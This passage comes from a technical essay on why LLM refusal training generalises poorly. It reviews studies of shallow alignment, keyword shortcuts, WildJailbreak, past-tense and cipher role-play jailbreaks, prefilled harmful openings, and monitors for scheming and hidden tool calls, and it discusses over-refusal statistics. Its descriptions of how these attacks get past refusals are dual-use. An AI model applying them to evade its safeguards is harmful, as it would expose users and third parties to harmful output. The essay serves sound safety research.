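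The team also needs to know how much of a difference could be due to chance. The standard error of a rate p measured on n independent prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). An ASR of 5% on 330 prompts has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/330), or about 1.2 percentage points. If B scores 5% and A scores 8%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points when the two samples are independent, so a gap of 3 points isn't convincing. Because both models are tested on the same prompts, the team can do better by looking only at the prompts where the models' results differ.

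For rates near zero, a Wilson interval is more accurate than adding and subtracting two standard errors. It gives 3.1% to 7.9% for the 5% result. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports Wilson intervals, including a 95% interval of 2.3% to 6.9% for an ASR of 4.0% on 300 prompts. Even a result of zero in 330 is compatible with a true rate of about 1.2%.

These formulas assume that prompts are independent, which is doubtful within a family. A model that fails on one kind of fraud will often fail on another. With 110 requests per family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 109 × 0.1, or 11.9, and the standard error rises from 1.2 points to about 4.1. Reducing that error would require more families, since adding prompts to the same three would hardly help. The team should also publish the rate for each family, because an average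 of 5% could mean 5% in every family or 15% in one and 0% in the other two.

An attacker can retry a refused request, and Qi and colleagues point out that repeated sampling with varied settings can sometimes get past a refusal by itself. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded would be 64%. A report should therefore state whether its attack success rate is an average over attempts or the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked.

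Finally, the team should train several models on each dataset, using different random seeds. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that models with the same training can have different weaknesses, and adding test prompts won't average out those differences. The team should treat B as better only if the gap between the datasets is clearly larger than the gaps between runs on the same dataset.

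## Why training settles on a shortcut

Each training step changes a model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss on its examples. If the model can lower the loss by changing only the first few words of its answer, or by relying on one alarming word in the request, training does little to teach it anything deeper. These two shortcuts have different causes, so data that removes one may not remove the other.

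### Blocking a harmful answer at its first token

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Qi and colleagues use this to build an extreme case. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful answer to it, with tokens h₁, h₂ and so on. Then

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂ h₃ … | x, h₁)

Suppose training lowers the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never gives this answer on its own. But because the second factor is still 1, the model always completes the answer if someone else supplies the first token.

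The same happens with less extreme numbers. Suppose model A gives the first token a probability of 0.001 and the rest of the answer, given that token, 0.9, while model B has these two probabilities swapped. Both give the whole answer a probability of 0.0009, so a training objective that depends only on that probability scores them equally. But after the first token, A completes the answer 90% of the time and B does so 0.1% of the time.

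Human demonstrations don't correct this because, as Qi and colleagues point out, people don't naturally write part of a harmful answer and then refuse. Their refusals start at the first word, so the data contains no examples of refusing after a harmful start, and the loss doesn't depend on what the model would do there.

Training that rewards or penalises the model's own answers can discourage it from continuing after a harmful opening, but only when it produces such an opening, and these become rare as training succeeds. If a model opens harmfully once in 10,000 answers, and training samples eight answers to each of 1,000 harmful prompts, a full pass will produce 0.8 harmful openings on average, so the model is hardly ever penalised for continuing one.

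Preference pairs can include a full harmful answer, so they expose the model to text that follows a harmful start. But the DPO loss depends on the answer's total log probability, and a large drop in the first token's log probability lowers that total as much as the same drop spread over the whole answer.

### Why later tokens change so little

The two-factor case shows that a shallow solution exists, but not why training tends to find it when deeper ones would also lower the loss. Several researchers have looked for the reason in the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each example makes to the weights.

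In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from a language model's tendency to continue whatever text has begun. They define a base model as having autoregressive consistency on a dataset if, for any small ε, there is a position t_c after which the model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. For example, once a refusal has started, the base model can already predict most of what follows.

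Training on a token the model already predicts confidently changes the weights very little. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the correct token's score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The magnitude is 0.95 for an unexpected "I" with p = 0.05, but only 0.01 for a late token with p = 0.99.

Proposition 2.1 of the paper is a related result for the whole next-token distribution. After position t_c, the gradient of these probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights affect the scores. With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.14C. Proposition 2.2 applies this to SFT and DPO, where the loss gradient therefore comes mainly from tokens up to t_c. A further theorem extends the argument over many training steps. Late predictions barely change in one step, so in the next step they are still confident and their gradients are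 still small.

The evidence supports only a weaker version of the assumption than the proposition needs. Lyu and colleagues gave the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability the models assigned to the actual next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. They call this a soft version of the assumption and note that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do. But with ε = 0.5 the limit is C, so the proposition no longer guarantees any reduction. The average push on late tokens would also be about half of its maximum, and a refusal has many more late tokens than early ones. One Llama-2 refusal that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long.

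The theorem about many steps also requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of steps grows, so it covers only training that moves the weights a limited total distance. Autoregressive consistency explains well why openings change first, but it explains less completely why the rest would stay unchanged through long training. This consistency can also undo a refusal that has already begun. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage partway through a refusal often makes the model continue harmfully.

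In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the pattern to a token's position in the answer. The paper is the published version of the study that counted the tokens to which a base model assigns a higher probability than its aligned version does. They argue that late tokens would get weaker gradients because they depend on longer contexts, which supposedly dilutes their signal, while early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive gradient from many parts of the loss. Training would then transform the start of an answer and leave the rest incompletely learned.

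The dilution argument is doubtful for a transformer, the kind of network behind these models. Every token passes through the same number of layers, attention connects distant tokens directly, and the same weights are used at every position. Early activations do receive gradient from later predictions, but that alone doesn't mean the loss on late tokens has little effect on the shared weights.

Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, but the evidence they present comes from the models' outputs. In harmful contexts, the number of tokens that the base model preferred was 45 over the first three positions and 35 from about the fifteenth onwards. If such tokens are a sign of unfinished learning, it is odd to find more of them in the early positions, where training changed the model most. Bach and colleagues attribute the early ones to competition between old and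 new preferences and the later ones to a lack of signal, but the count alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and other structural elements, not harmful words.

An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct provides better evidence that the preferences remaining from the base model matter. During generation, the scores of tokens that the base model preferred were lowered in proportion to the difference between the two models. After a four-token harmful opening, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on general benchmarks moved by no more than one or two points, though the score on ToxiGen, a toxic-language test, fell from 53.3 to 48.6. The base model's preferences therefore seem to help harmful answers continue, but the experiment doesn't show that they remain because of weak gradients.

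For reinforcement learning, the cause may be that later tokens no longer affect the reward. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that minimises expected harm plus a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Let Hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first t tokens. Position t then contributes

E [ Cov( Hₜ , ∇ log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

to the gradient of expected harm. The covariance is over possible choices of the token yₜ, and the average E is over the openings that the model itself produces. A position contributes only if different tokens there would lead to different amounts of harm.

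If opening with "I" leads to an expected harm of 0.02 and opening with "Sure" leads to 0.9 (invented numbers), the choice between them produces a strong training signal. If the expected harm after "Sure, here is" stays at 0.9 whichever token comes next, that position produces no signal. Young uses "harm horizon" to mean the position after which harm can no longer change, and proves that the gradient of expected harm is exactly zero beyond it.

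The proof holds only for answers whose opening fully determines the harm. A model that sometimes recovers from a harmful start still gets some training signal after that start. But the average is taken over the model's own answers, so that signal shrinks as harmful openings become rare. This is a mathematical version of the problem Qi and colleagues described.

| Account | Why late tokens change little | Evidence |
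|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, for SFT and DPO | The base model already predicts them with confidence | A proof, and measured probabilities that support a softer assumption |
| Bach and colleagues, for SFT, DPO and RLHF | The training signal weakens with position | Output measurements by position, and an intervention during writing |
| Young, for training against expected harm | The opening has already determined the harm | A proof, without experiments |

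The assessment-writing model in *ShallowDefend* helps distinguish between these explanations. If position itself weakened the signal, safety training should have changed the model's first tokens most, but the change peaked near its decision. Overwriting the decision also made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. Both results fit Young's account better than one based on position alone. But training also made the reply after the decision more robust, so it changed the later tokens too.

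Under Young's theory, late divergence also need not mean that alignment is deep. All positions share the same weights, so training on openings can change late predictions as a side effect, without making recovery more likely.

For ordinary supervised refusal data, a simpler cause may matter more than any of these. The late tokens in a refusal follow a refusing start, so even if they produced large gradients, training on them would mainly teach the model to finish a refusal it has begun. To teach it to break off a harmful answer, the data has to contain harmful openings.

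### How a cue in the request becomes the rule

The usual explanation for why a model would refuse because of a word in the prompt is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest rule that fits their training data. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), Geirhos and colleagues named shortcut learning in 2020, and Shah and colleagues traced it to simplicity bias the same year. An earlier study had found that the language model BERT predicted whether one sentence followed from another partly from the number of words they shared.

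A single word such as "steal" is usually an easier signal to learn than intent, because the word looks the same in every prompt while intent depends on the whole request. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) applies this reasoning to models trained to reject prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model processes. The training labels distinguish only benign prompts from malicious ones. The malicious prompts often share stock phrases and separators, and the injected instruction often comes late in the prompt. If the data contains no harmless prompts with these features, training does not penalize the model for rejecting every prompt that has them.

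In an invented example, a refusal dataset has 1,000 harmful prompts, of which 980 contain a cue, and 1,000 harmless prompts, of which 20 contain it. A rule that refuses whenever the cue is present and answers otherwise handles 980 prompts of each kind correctly, or 98% of the total. The table shows how adding different kinds of prompt to this dataset affects the rule.

| Prompts added | Rule's accuracy | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
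|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 harmful, from the same source | 98.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 500 harmless, all without the cue | 98.4% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 500 harmless, all with the cue | 78.4% | 2.0% | 34.7% |
| 500 harmful, all without the cue | 78.4% | 34.7% | 2.0% |

Doubling the number of harmful prompts doesn't change the shortcut's accuracy, because the new prompts contain the cue as often as the old ones, even if their topics vary widely. Adding general harmless chat makes the shortcut slightly more accurate, since such chat rarely contains the cue. Larger or more varied datasets help against this shortcut only if they break the correlation between the cue and the label.

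Each addition in the last two rows cuts the shortcut's accuracy to 78.4%, but through opposite errors. Training on harmless prompts with the cue penalises over-refusal, while training on harmful prompts without it penalises answering when the model should refuse. If a developer adds only one kind, training barely penalises the other error.

The change in loss shows the incentive more clearly. Suppose a model could detect only the cue and gave the best possible probabilities from it. Its average loss on the label, using natural logarithms, would be about 0.10 on the original dataset and 0.43 after either of the last two additions. After either addition, a better rule could therefore reduce the loss by more than four times as much as before.

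Unlike prompts in the toy case, real prompts contain many overlapping cues, so a model can replace one shortcut with another. If all 500 new harmless prompts came from one generator and ended in a question mark, the rule "refuse the cue unless there is a question mark" would be nearly as accurate as the original shortcut was before they were added. The toy case also leaves out a large model's ability to memorise exceptions. The original dataset has only 40, and memorising them would bring the training loss close to zero without improving the model's understanding of harm. Doubling the harmful prompts adds 20 more exceptions, which could help if training gave them extra weight.

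Models may also already have a usable representation of harm from pretraining, in which case intent could be easier to learn than the toy case implies. And the calculation measures only how well one rule fits the data, so it can't be used to predict which rule a model will learn instead. Several models can fit the same training data equally well and behave differently in use, a problem known as underspecification.

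Even so, results from real models fit the explanation. *The Autonomy Tax* reports that detection rates for the defences it tested fell by 45 to 56 percentage points on attacks designed to avoid the learned shortcuts. It attributes the drop to training data in which keywords, positions and specialist terms correlated closely with the attack label.

Refusal can also spread to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones before a model has learned to tell them apart. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked the probability of refusal while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that over-refusal appeared early. It then measured how strongly a training step on one prompt affects the model's response to another, using 25 toxic prompts, 25 that only seemed toxic and 25 ordinary ones. The effect between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts stayed particularly strong throughout training. Each step that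 makes the model more likely to refuse a burglary request will therefore tend to make it more likely to refuse a locked-out owner's question, unless other training examples counteract this.

A model that learns a shortcut for how to begin its answer may also rely more on shortcuts when judging the request. *Refuse without Refusal* found that formulaic openings in safety answers can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues in the request, even when those openings contain no explicit refusal. This may be because a fixed opening gives the model a single, easily learned response to associate with a cue.

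### Whether more diverse data can reach the shortcut

Young concludes that deep alignment "requires objective modification, not better optimization or more data". The case for this is strong if "more data" means more requests. The zero-gradient result applies to each prompt separately, so if the opening of the response determines the harm for every request, adding more varied requests still produces no gradient beyond the harm horizon. Training on broader requests can teach the model to open with a refusal more often, but not what to do after it has opened some other way.

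But a dataset can also vary where the refusal starts. A recovery example puts the refusal after a harmful opening, where the model assigns it a low probability, so the loss is large. Young's proposed change to the objective works in much the same way, by penalising the model for failing to recover, averaged over a chosen set of harmful openings. Young presents this as a theoretical justification for recovery data, so changing the objective and changing the data are partly different descriptions of the same change.

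The theory also suggests where such training will struggle. For positions beyond the harm horizon, Young shows that an ideal model trained with a penalty of strength β has a recovery probability of

σ( logit(p₀) + β )

where p₀ is the base model's probability of starting to recover at that token, logit(p) is log [p/(1 − p)], and σ turns the result back into a probability. With β = 5, a base probability of 1% becomes about 60%, but 0.1% becomes only 13%. If the base model almost never turns back deep in a harmful answer, training needs a much stronger push there. A stronger push also moves the model further from its base version, which may cost it some fluency or knowledge.

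Experiments support the view that training data can change a model's behaviour at late tokens, even though the training signal is weaker there. Bach and colleagues compared recovery examples with their own method, which changes the loss to penalise the tokens that the base model prefers. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate after a supplied opening fell from 23.0% to 0.8% with recovery examples and to 0.5% with their method. The test covered only one older model, though, and the supplied openings were much shorter than the passages of hundreds of tokens on which other recovery-trained models have failed.

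Young's argument takes the prompt as fixed, so it doesn't apply to cues in the request. Young notes that a model could be deeply aligned on its training prompts and shallow on new ones. Recovery examples don't solve that problem by themselves. If a builder turned all 1,000 harmful prompts in the invented dataset into recovery examples, the model might learn to abandon a harmful answer, but the cue would still predict with 98% accuracy when to refuse.

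## Adding more kinds of harmful request

People who ask for more diverse refusal data usually mean more kinds of harmful request. "Kind" can refer to the topic, such as fraud or arson, or to the form, such as a question about the past, a role-play or a request for an unusual type of output. If a cue in the training prompts predicts refusal, adding more requests from the same source leaves it just as reliable, but a new kind of request may lack the cue. Refusals learned on some topics carry over fairly well to other topics but much less reliably to new forms. Most of the evidence for broader data shows only that the added data fixes the specific failure it was written to fix.

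### How builders find new kinds

The simplest method starts from a taxonomy, a list of categories of harm, and has people or a model write requests for each category. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, one of the safety datasets in the Olmo 3 recipe. For this dataset, GPT-4 wrote 50,050 direct harmful requests across 13 risk categories. A taxonomy helps avoid missing topics, but one model writing 50,000 direct requests will probably phrase many of them alike.

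Alternatively, a model can rewrite existing requests in a new form. This takes little effort, but the dataset builder has to think of the form first, and someone has to check that the rewritten requests are still harmful.

The WildJailbreak team searched logs of real chatbot conversations for forms of harmful request they hadn't thought of. They took prompts from conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, tried them on a model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 that got a harmful answer. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics for getting past a refusal, such as presenting the harm as a joke. GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for these tactics and new ones, and found 105,438 instances. Grouping similar definitions together left 5,688 distinct tactics. The users' prompts contained an average of 6.3 tactics each, compared with 1.8 in a sample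 from HH-RLHF, an older public safety dataset.

Models then rewrote the direct requests, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics for each, and classifiers removed the results that had drifted off topic or lost their risk. The finished dataset has four parts:

- 50,050 direct harmful requests.
- 50,050 direct harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or topic.
- 82,728 adversarial harmful requests, which are direct harmful requests rewritten with the tactics.
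- 78,706 adversarial harmless requests, which look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful.

Each adversarial harmful request is paired with the same refusal that GPT-3.5 wrote for its direct counterpart, so the tactics add variety to the requests but not to the refusals.

### What each part of WildJailbreak contributes

WildJailbreak's makers measured the effect of each part of the dataset by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-2-7B on different parts of it, along with 300,000 general examples from which they had filtered out refusals. HarmBench tests direct requests. The adversarial test requests are new but similar to the training data, because the same process produced both. Users wrote and shared the jailbreak templates, which other researchers then collected.

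| Safety data added | ASR, direct requests | ASR, adversarial requests | ASR, users' templates | Over-refusal, adversarial harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct, harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 2.0% |
| Direct, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Adversarial, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
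| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on direct requests about many topics nearly eliminated harmful answers to other direct requests, including those in a benchmark from a different source. It did little to reduce harmful answers when requests for the same kinds of harm were adversarial, and the attack success rate (ASR) on those stayed above 57%. Training on adversarial requests transferred better to direct ones, but it still left an ASR of 20.8% on them, even though direct requests should be easier to refuse.

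The results on users' templates are the most informative about unfamiliar attacks. Training on adversarial harmful requests alone lowered ASR on these templates to 44.3%, and adding adversarial harmless requests lowered it to 16.0%. The harmless examples may have helped by keeping the model from learning to refuse anything that looks like a WildJailbreak prompt, a rule that fails on templates that look different. The model trained without them had an over-refusal rate of 54.8%, which suggests that it learned this rule. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because adding the harmless examples also increased the total amount of safety data. The templates may also be less unfamiliar than they seem, since they circulated widely online and some may have been in the chat logs.

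The amount of safety data also mattered. Adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 general ones already made a large difference. Raising the combined score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones above 95% took up to 60,000 safety examples.

Adding new harmful requests doesn't help if the answers paired with them are bad. Fine-tuning on a mixture of older public safety datasets gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 66.0% on direct requests, which was worse than using no safety data. The paper suggests that this is because the datasets were made for preference training, where the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one. That answer can still be a bad example to fine-tune on. The original general data had a similar problem, because some of its answers to harmful requests began by refusing and then complied.

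### Refusals that stopped at the past tense

Refusal training data can miss even ordinary ways of phrasing a harmful request. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They made up to 20 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt got a harmful answer to the original request. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama-3 8B. A single attempt was enough for 57% of the requests to GPT-4o.

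These models are now old, and the exact rates depend on the judge. GPT-4o's rate was 65% with a stricter judge based on Llama-3 70B, but either figure is far above the rate for direct requests. OpenAI's o1 models also had a separate filter on incoming prompts, which blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

The rewriting changed commands into questions as well as changing the tense, and a model whose harmful training examples were mostly commands can be less likely to refuse questions. Questions about the future partly control for this. They worked less well than questions about the past on all eight models in the main comparison, but still reached a 61% attack success rate on GPT-4o. The past tense therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of the question form. The attack was weakest on topics such as harassment and disinformation, and Andriushchenko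 and Flammarion suspect that telltale words in those requests were enough to trigger a refusal.

They contrast this failure with earlier studies in which safety training in English carried over to other languages. They guess, but didn't test, that a model represents a sentence and its translation similarly but has to represent different tenses differently. If so, developers could cover some kinds of variety with almost no extra examples, while other changes that seem smaller would need their own.

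To test a fix, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal, and then tested it on the other 50. They varied how much ordinary conversation they mixed into the training data, and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

| Refusals as a share of the training data | ASR, direct | ASR, past tense | Over-refusal |
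|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 0% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked on requests that weren't in the training data, so the model had learned something more general than how to refuse 50 particular requests. But over-refusal rose sharply as refusals made up a larger share of the training data. The number of refusals stayed at 394, and their share rose only because the amount of ordinary conversation fell, from about 19,300 examples at 2% refusals to about 900 at 30%. The result is better read as a warning against using too little ordinary conversation than against using too many refusals.

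It is also unclear what the model learned. Every past-tense rewrite in the refusal data was harmful, so a model could do well by refusing any question about what people did in the past. The over-refusal test did not check for this, because its harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic, not tense. A set of harmless history questions would have shown whether it happened. The study shows that a few hundred examples can close the past-tense gap, but it did not test the repaired models on the future tense or any other new wording, so it is unknown whether those examples help with other gaps.

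### More requests from the same source

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on either a small refusal dataset (800 harmful requests and 2,500 helpful examples) or a larger one (5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 helpful examples). The harmful requests in both were random samples from one dataset, so the larger set was not designed to be more diverse. They tested direct requests and four kinds of attack that were absent from training: users' jailbreak templates, a role-play in which the model is told that the conversation is in cipher, past-tense questions, and persuasive framing.

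The first two columns of results use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The last two use repeated sampling, explained below.

| Test requests | Number | 800 harmful requests | 5,000 harmful requests | 5,000, best of 8 | 5,000, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 200 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreak templates | 200 | 31.5% | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% |
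| Cipher role-play | 200 | 50.0% | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% |
| Past tense | 100 | 66.0% | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Persuasion | 50 | 84.0% | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |

Even 800 requests were enough for a low ASR on direct requests from other benchmarks. With 5,000, ASR fell on past-tense questions but rose on the other three unseen kinds. The increase on persuasion is four prompts out of 50 and could easily be chance. The increase on jailbreak templates is nearly three standard errors, so it is less likely to be chance, although it comes from only one training run at each size.

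The 70-billion-parameter version showed a different mix of gains and losses. More data lowered ASR for the past tense (69% to 40%) and persuasion (86% to 72%) but raised it for templates (55% to 70%). On the cipher role-play, the larger set raised ASR for Gemma-2-9B (56.0% to 87.5%), Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, as well as for the smaller Llama. But it lowered ASR on direct requests in every model.

This doesn't show that the harmful requests made the models less safe, because the helpful data grew 12-fold while the harmful requests grew about sixfold. The 8B model's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 8.3% to 63.1%. A model that has become much better at following instructions may also be more likely to follow those in a jailbreak. Isolating the effect of the harmful requests would require keeping the helpful data the same.

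### Whether the model already knows better

Wang and colleagues tested whether the model fails on unseen attacks because it lacks the ability to handle them or because it doesn't use what it knows. They sampled up to 128 answers to each prompt, with more randomness. Taking the best of 128 answers lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 60% on average compared with greedy decoding. They concluded that the model has enough safety knowledge from pretraining, but refusal training doesn't make it use that knowledge consistently.

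A falling ASR is less impressive than it sounds under this kind of scoring. The paper doesn't spell out the rule, but the figures make sense only if one safe answer among the N counts as a successful defence. Suppose each answer has an independent probability q of being safe. Then the attack still counts as successful with probability

(1 − q)ᴺ

A model that answers harmfully 98% of the time (q = 0.02) would have an ASR of 85% for N = 8 and under 8% for N = 128. Base models with no refusal training sometimes give safe answers, so they would score well too. The judge, Llama Guard 3, can also count a garbled answer as safe.

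The table allows a rough test of how widespread the occasional safe answers are. If q were the same for every prompt, the ASR for the best of 64 would be the eighth power of the ASR for the best of 8. For persuasion that would be 0.64⁸, or about 3%, but the measured rate was 32%, so the prompts differ a great deal. Some got a safe answer within eight tries even though the greedy answer was harmful, which is consistent with the model being close to refusing. But 16 of the 50 got no safe answer in 64 tries, and for those there is little sign that the model has knowledge it isn't using.

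The effect of sampling more answers also depends on how success is counted. Andriushchenko and Flammarion counted an attack as successful if any attempt worked, so more attempts raised ASR. ASR fell with more answers in Wang and colleagues' study because they counted a defence as successful if any answer was safe. Both results are what one would expect from a model whose refusals are unstable. Outside the laboratory, the attacker is usually the one who can retry.

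Their second piece of evidence is a plot of the model's activations for each group of prompts, reduced to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. After refusal training, direct harmful requests formed a cluster separate from helpful ones. The unseen attacks were apart from the direct harmful requests and overlapped with the helpful ones. The pattern was similar at all four layers they showed.

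They interpret the plots with a standard inequality from the theory of domain adaptation, which concerns models that learn from one kind of data and have to work on another:

ε_test ≤ ε_train + d(p_train, p_test) + λ

Here ε is the error rate, d measures how far apart the training and test prompts are in the model's representation, and λ is error that can't be removed. More data of the same kind can lower ε_train, but if d is large, the inequality no longer guarantees a low error on the new attacks. The error could still be low, because the inequality only gives an upper limit.

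The plots are suggestive, but a two-dimensional plot can hide a difference along a third direction. This matters because Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. If the attacks and helpful requests overlapped in every direction, the model wouldn't distinguish them at all, which would be hard to reconcile with the claim that it still represents the attacks as harmful.

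For comparison, Wang and colleagues plotted two models whose safety training had acted directly on their activations. In those plots, the attacks were clearly separate from helpful requests. But both models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had an attack success rate of 2% on the templates and 0% on the cipher role-play, so some of the separation may have existed before the extra training.

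On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of Wang and colleagues' reading. For many unseen attacks, the model sometimes produces a safe answer, so it already has the ability to do so. This is a reason to change what the training answers teach, as Wang and colleagues do by training models to reason about each request before answering. It is weaker evidence that models never need new kinds of request in their training data.

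### Training on every kind but one

A cleaner test of diversity would add kinds of harmful request to the training data one at a time and test the model on a kind that was left out. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, did this for monitors, classifiers that read a conversation and flag unsafe behaviour. Their results concern classifiers, not models that refuse, and only one of their seven test sets, the jailbreak set, is close to refusal data. The other six contain misbehaviour by an assistant, such as lying about a failed tool call or flattering the user. The design is still worth following because they controlled the monitors' training data.

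One study trained monitors on a deliberately narrow set of safe and unsafe conversations and set the threshold so that they wrongly flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The monitor based on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but an average of 31.3% across the seven unfamiliar kinds.

Next, they trained one monitor for each unfamiliar kind, adding only that kind to the original data. For a given test set, the "union" is the share of conversations caught by at least one of the six monitors whose added kind differed from the test set's. They compared this with one monitor trained on all six of those kinds together. Both can benefit if a test set resembles one of the added sets, so if the single monitor does better, learning from many kinds at once has probably taught it something more general.

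| Kind left out of training | Original data only | Union of six monitors | One monitor, six added kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Lying about tool results | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

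Training a single monitor on many kinds of failure together helped a lot with scheming and hidden tool calls. On most of the others, it made little difference or did slightly worse than the union. Scheming was the only kind where it clearly helped across all six base models tested. On jailbreaks, it did worse than the union in five of the six. The authors conclude that diversity helps with some unfamiliar failures but that developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

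The comparison probably understates the benefit of diversity a little. Each monitor in the union has its own false alarms, so together the six could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the single monitor flags 1%. Allowing more false alarms also lets the union catch more failures. Compared with the original data, the six added kinds improved the Gemma 2 9B monitor on every test set, but the gain on insecure code was less than two percentage points, so even six new kinds of failure can leave another one almost entirely undetected.

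### When the answer takes another form

Harmful requests can also differ in the kind of output they ask for. Some models that accept images can answer a question in words or return coordinates that mark an object in the picture, which a robot or a program can act on. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, made 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair have the same image and intent, but one asks for words and the other for coordinates.

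All five models tested, not just the small or old ones, refused requests for coordinates less often than requests for words. When the requests involved social stereotypes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused less than half as many requests for coordinates as requests for words. When they involved direct harm, the five models refused an average of 62.9% of requests for words and 19.4% of requests for coordinates.

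They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B with safety data in either form or both. The table shows refusal rates for direct harm, which was among the training topics, and for physical hazards around robots, which was not. Higher is better except in the last column, which shows over-refusal on a separate set of harmless questions answered in words.

| Form of the safety data | Coordinates, direct harm | Coordinates, robot hazards | Words, direct harm | Words, robot hazards | Over-refusal |
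|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9.7% | 4.9% | 78.0% | 45.7% | 15.3% |
| Words only | 1.8% | 3.0% | 86.5% | 63.4% | 27.3% |
| Coordinates only | 94.2% | 71.3% | 95.6% | 84.8% | 55.0% |
| Both | 96.5% | 68.9% | 92.9% | 79.9% | 24.7% |

Safety data in words didn't carry over to requests for coordinates, and the model refused those less often than before. All versions in the table except the first were also trained on ordinary requests for coordinates, to preserve that skill. The training data contained no refusals of such requests, so the model probably learned to comply with them.

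Safety data in coordinate form did carry over to words. The comparison between the two conditions isn't fair, because one had 20 refusals in words and the other had 100 in coordinates. But Shayegani and colleagues point out that the 20 were enough to raise refusals in words on two of the three topics, so a shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the difference.

The model that showed transfer from coordinates to words also had an over-refusal rate of 55.0%. In its training data, refusals were in plain language and compliant answers were coordinates, so nearly everything it learned to write in words may have been a refusal. Part of the apparent transfer could therefore be a greater tendency to refuse when answering in words. Results from a different version of the training suggest that this does not explain all of the transfer. In that version, refusals used the coordinate format, with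 a dummy location, and the data contained no refusals of word-form requests. Refusals in words still rose, from 78.0% to 86.8% for direct harm and from 45.7% to 88.4% for robot hazards, and the over-refusal rate was 27.0%.

Refusals transferred much better across topics than from words to coordinates. When the training data included requests in both words and coordinates, refusals of coordinate requests about robot hazards rose from 4.9% to 68.9%, although the data contained no such hazards. The rate was 97.2% for harm to a person, 64.0% for harm to property and 59.0% for harm to the robot, so refusals transferred less well to the less familiar kinds of harm.

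### Choosing which attacks to include

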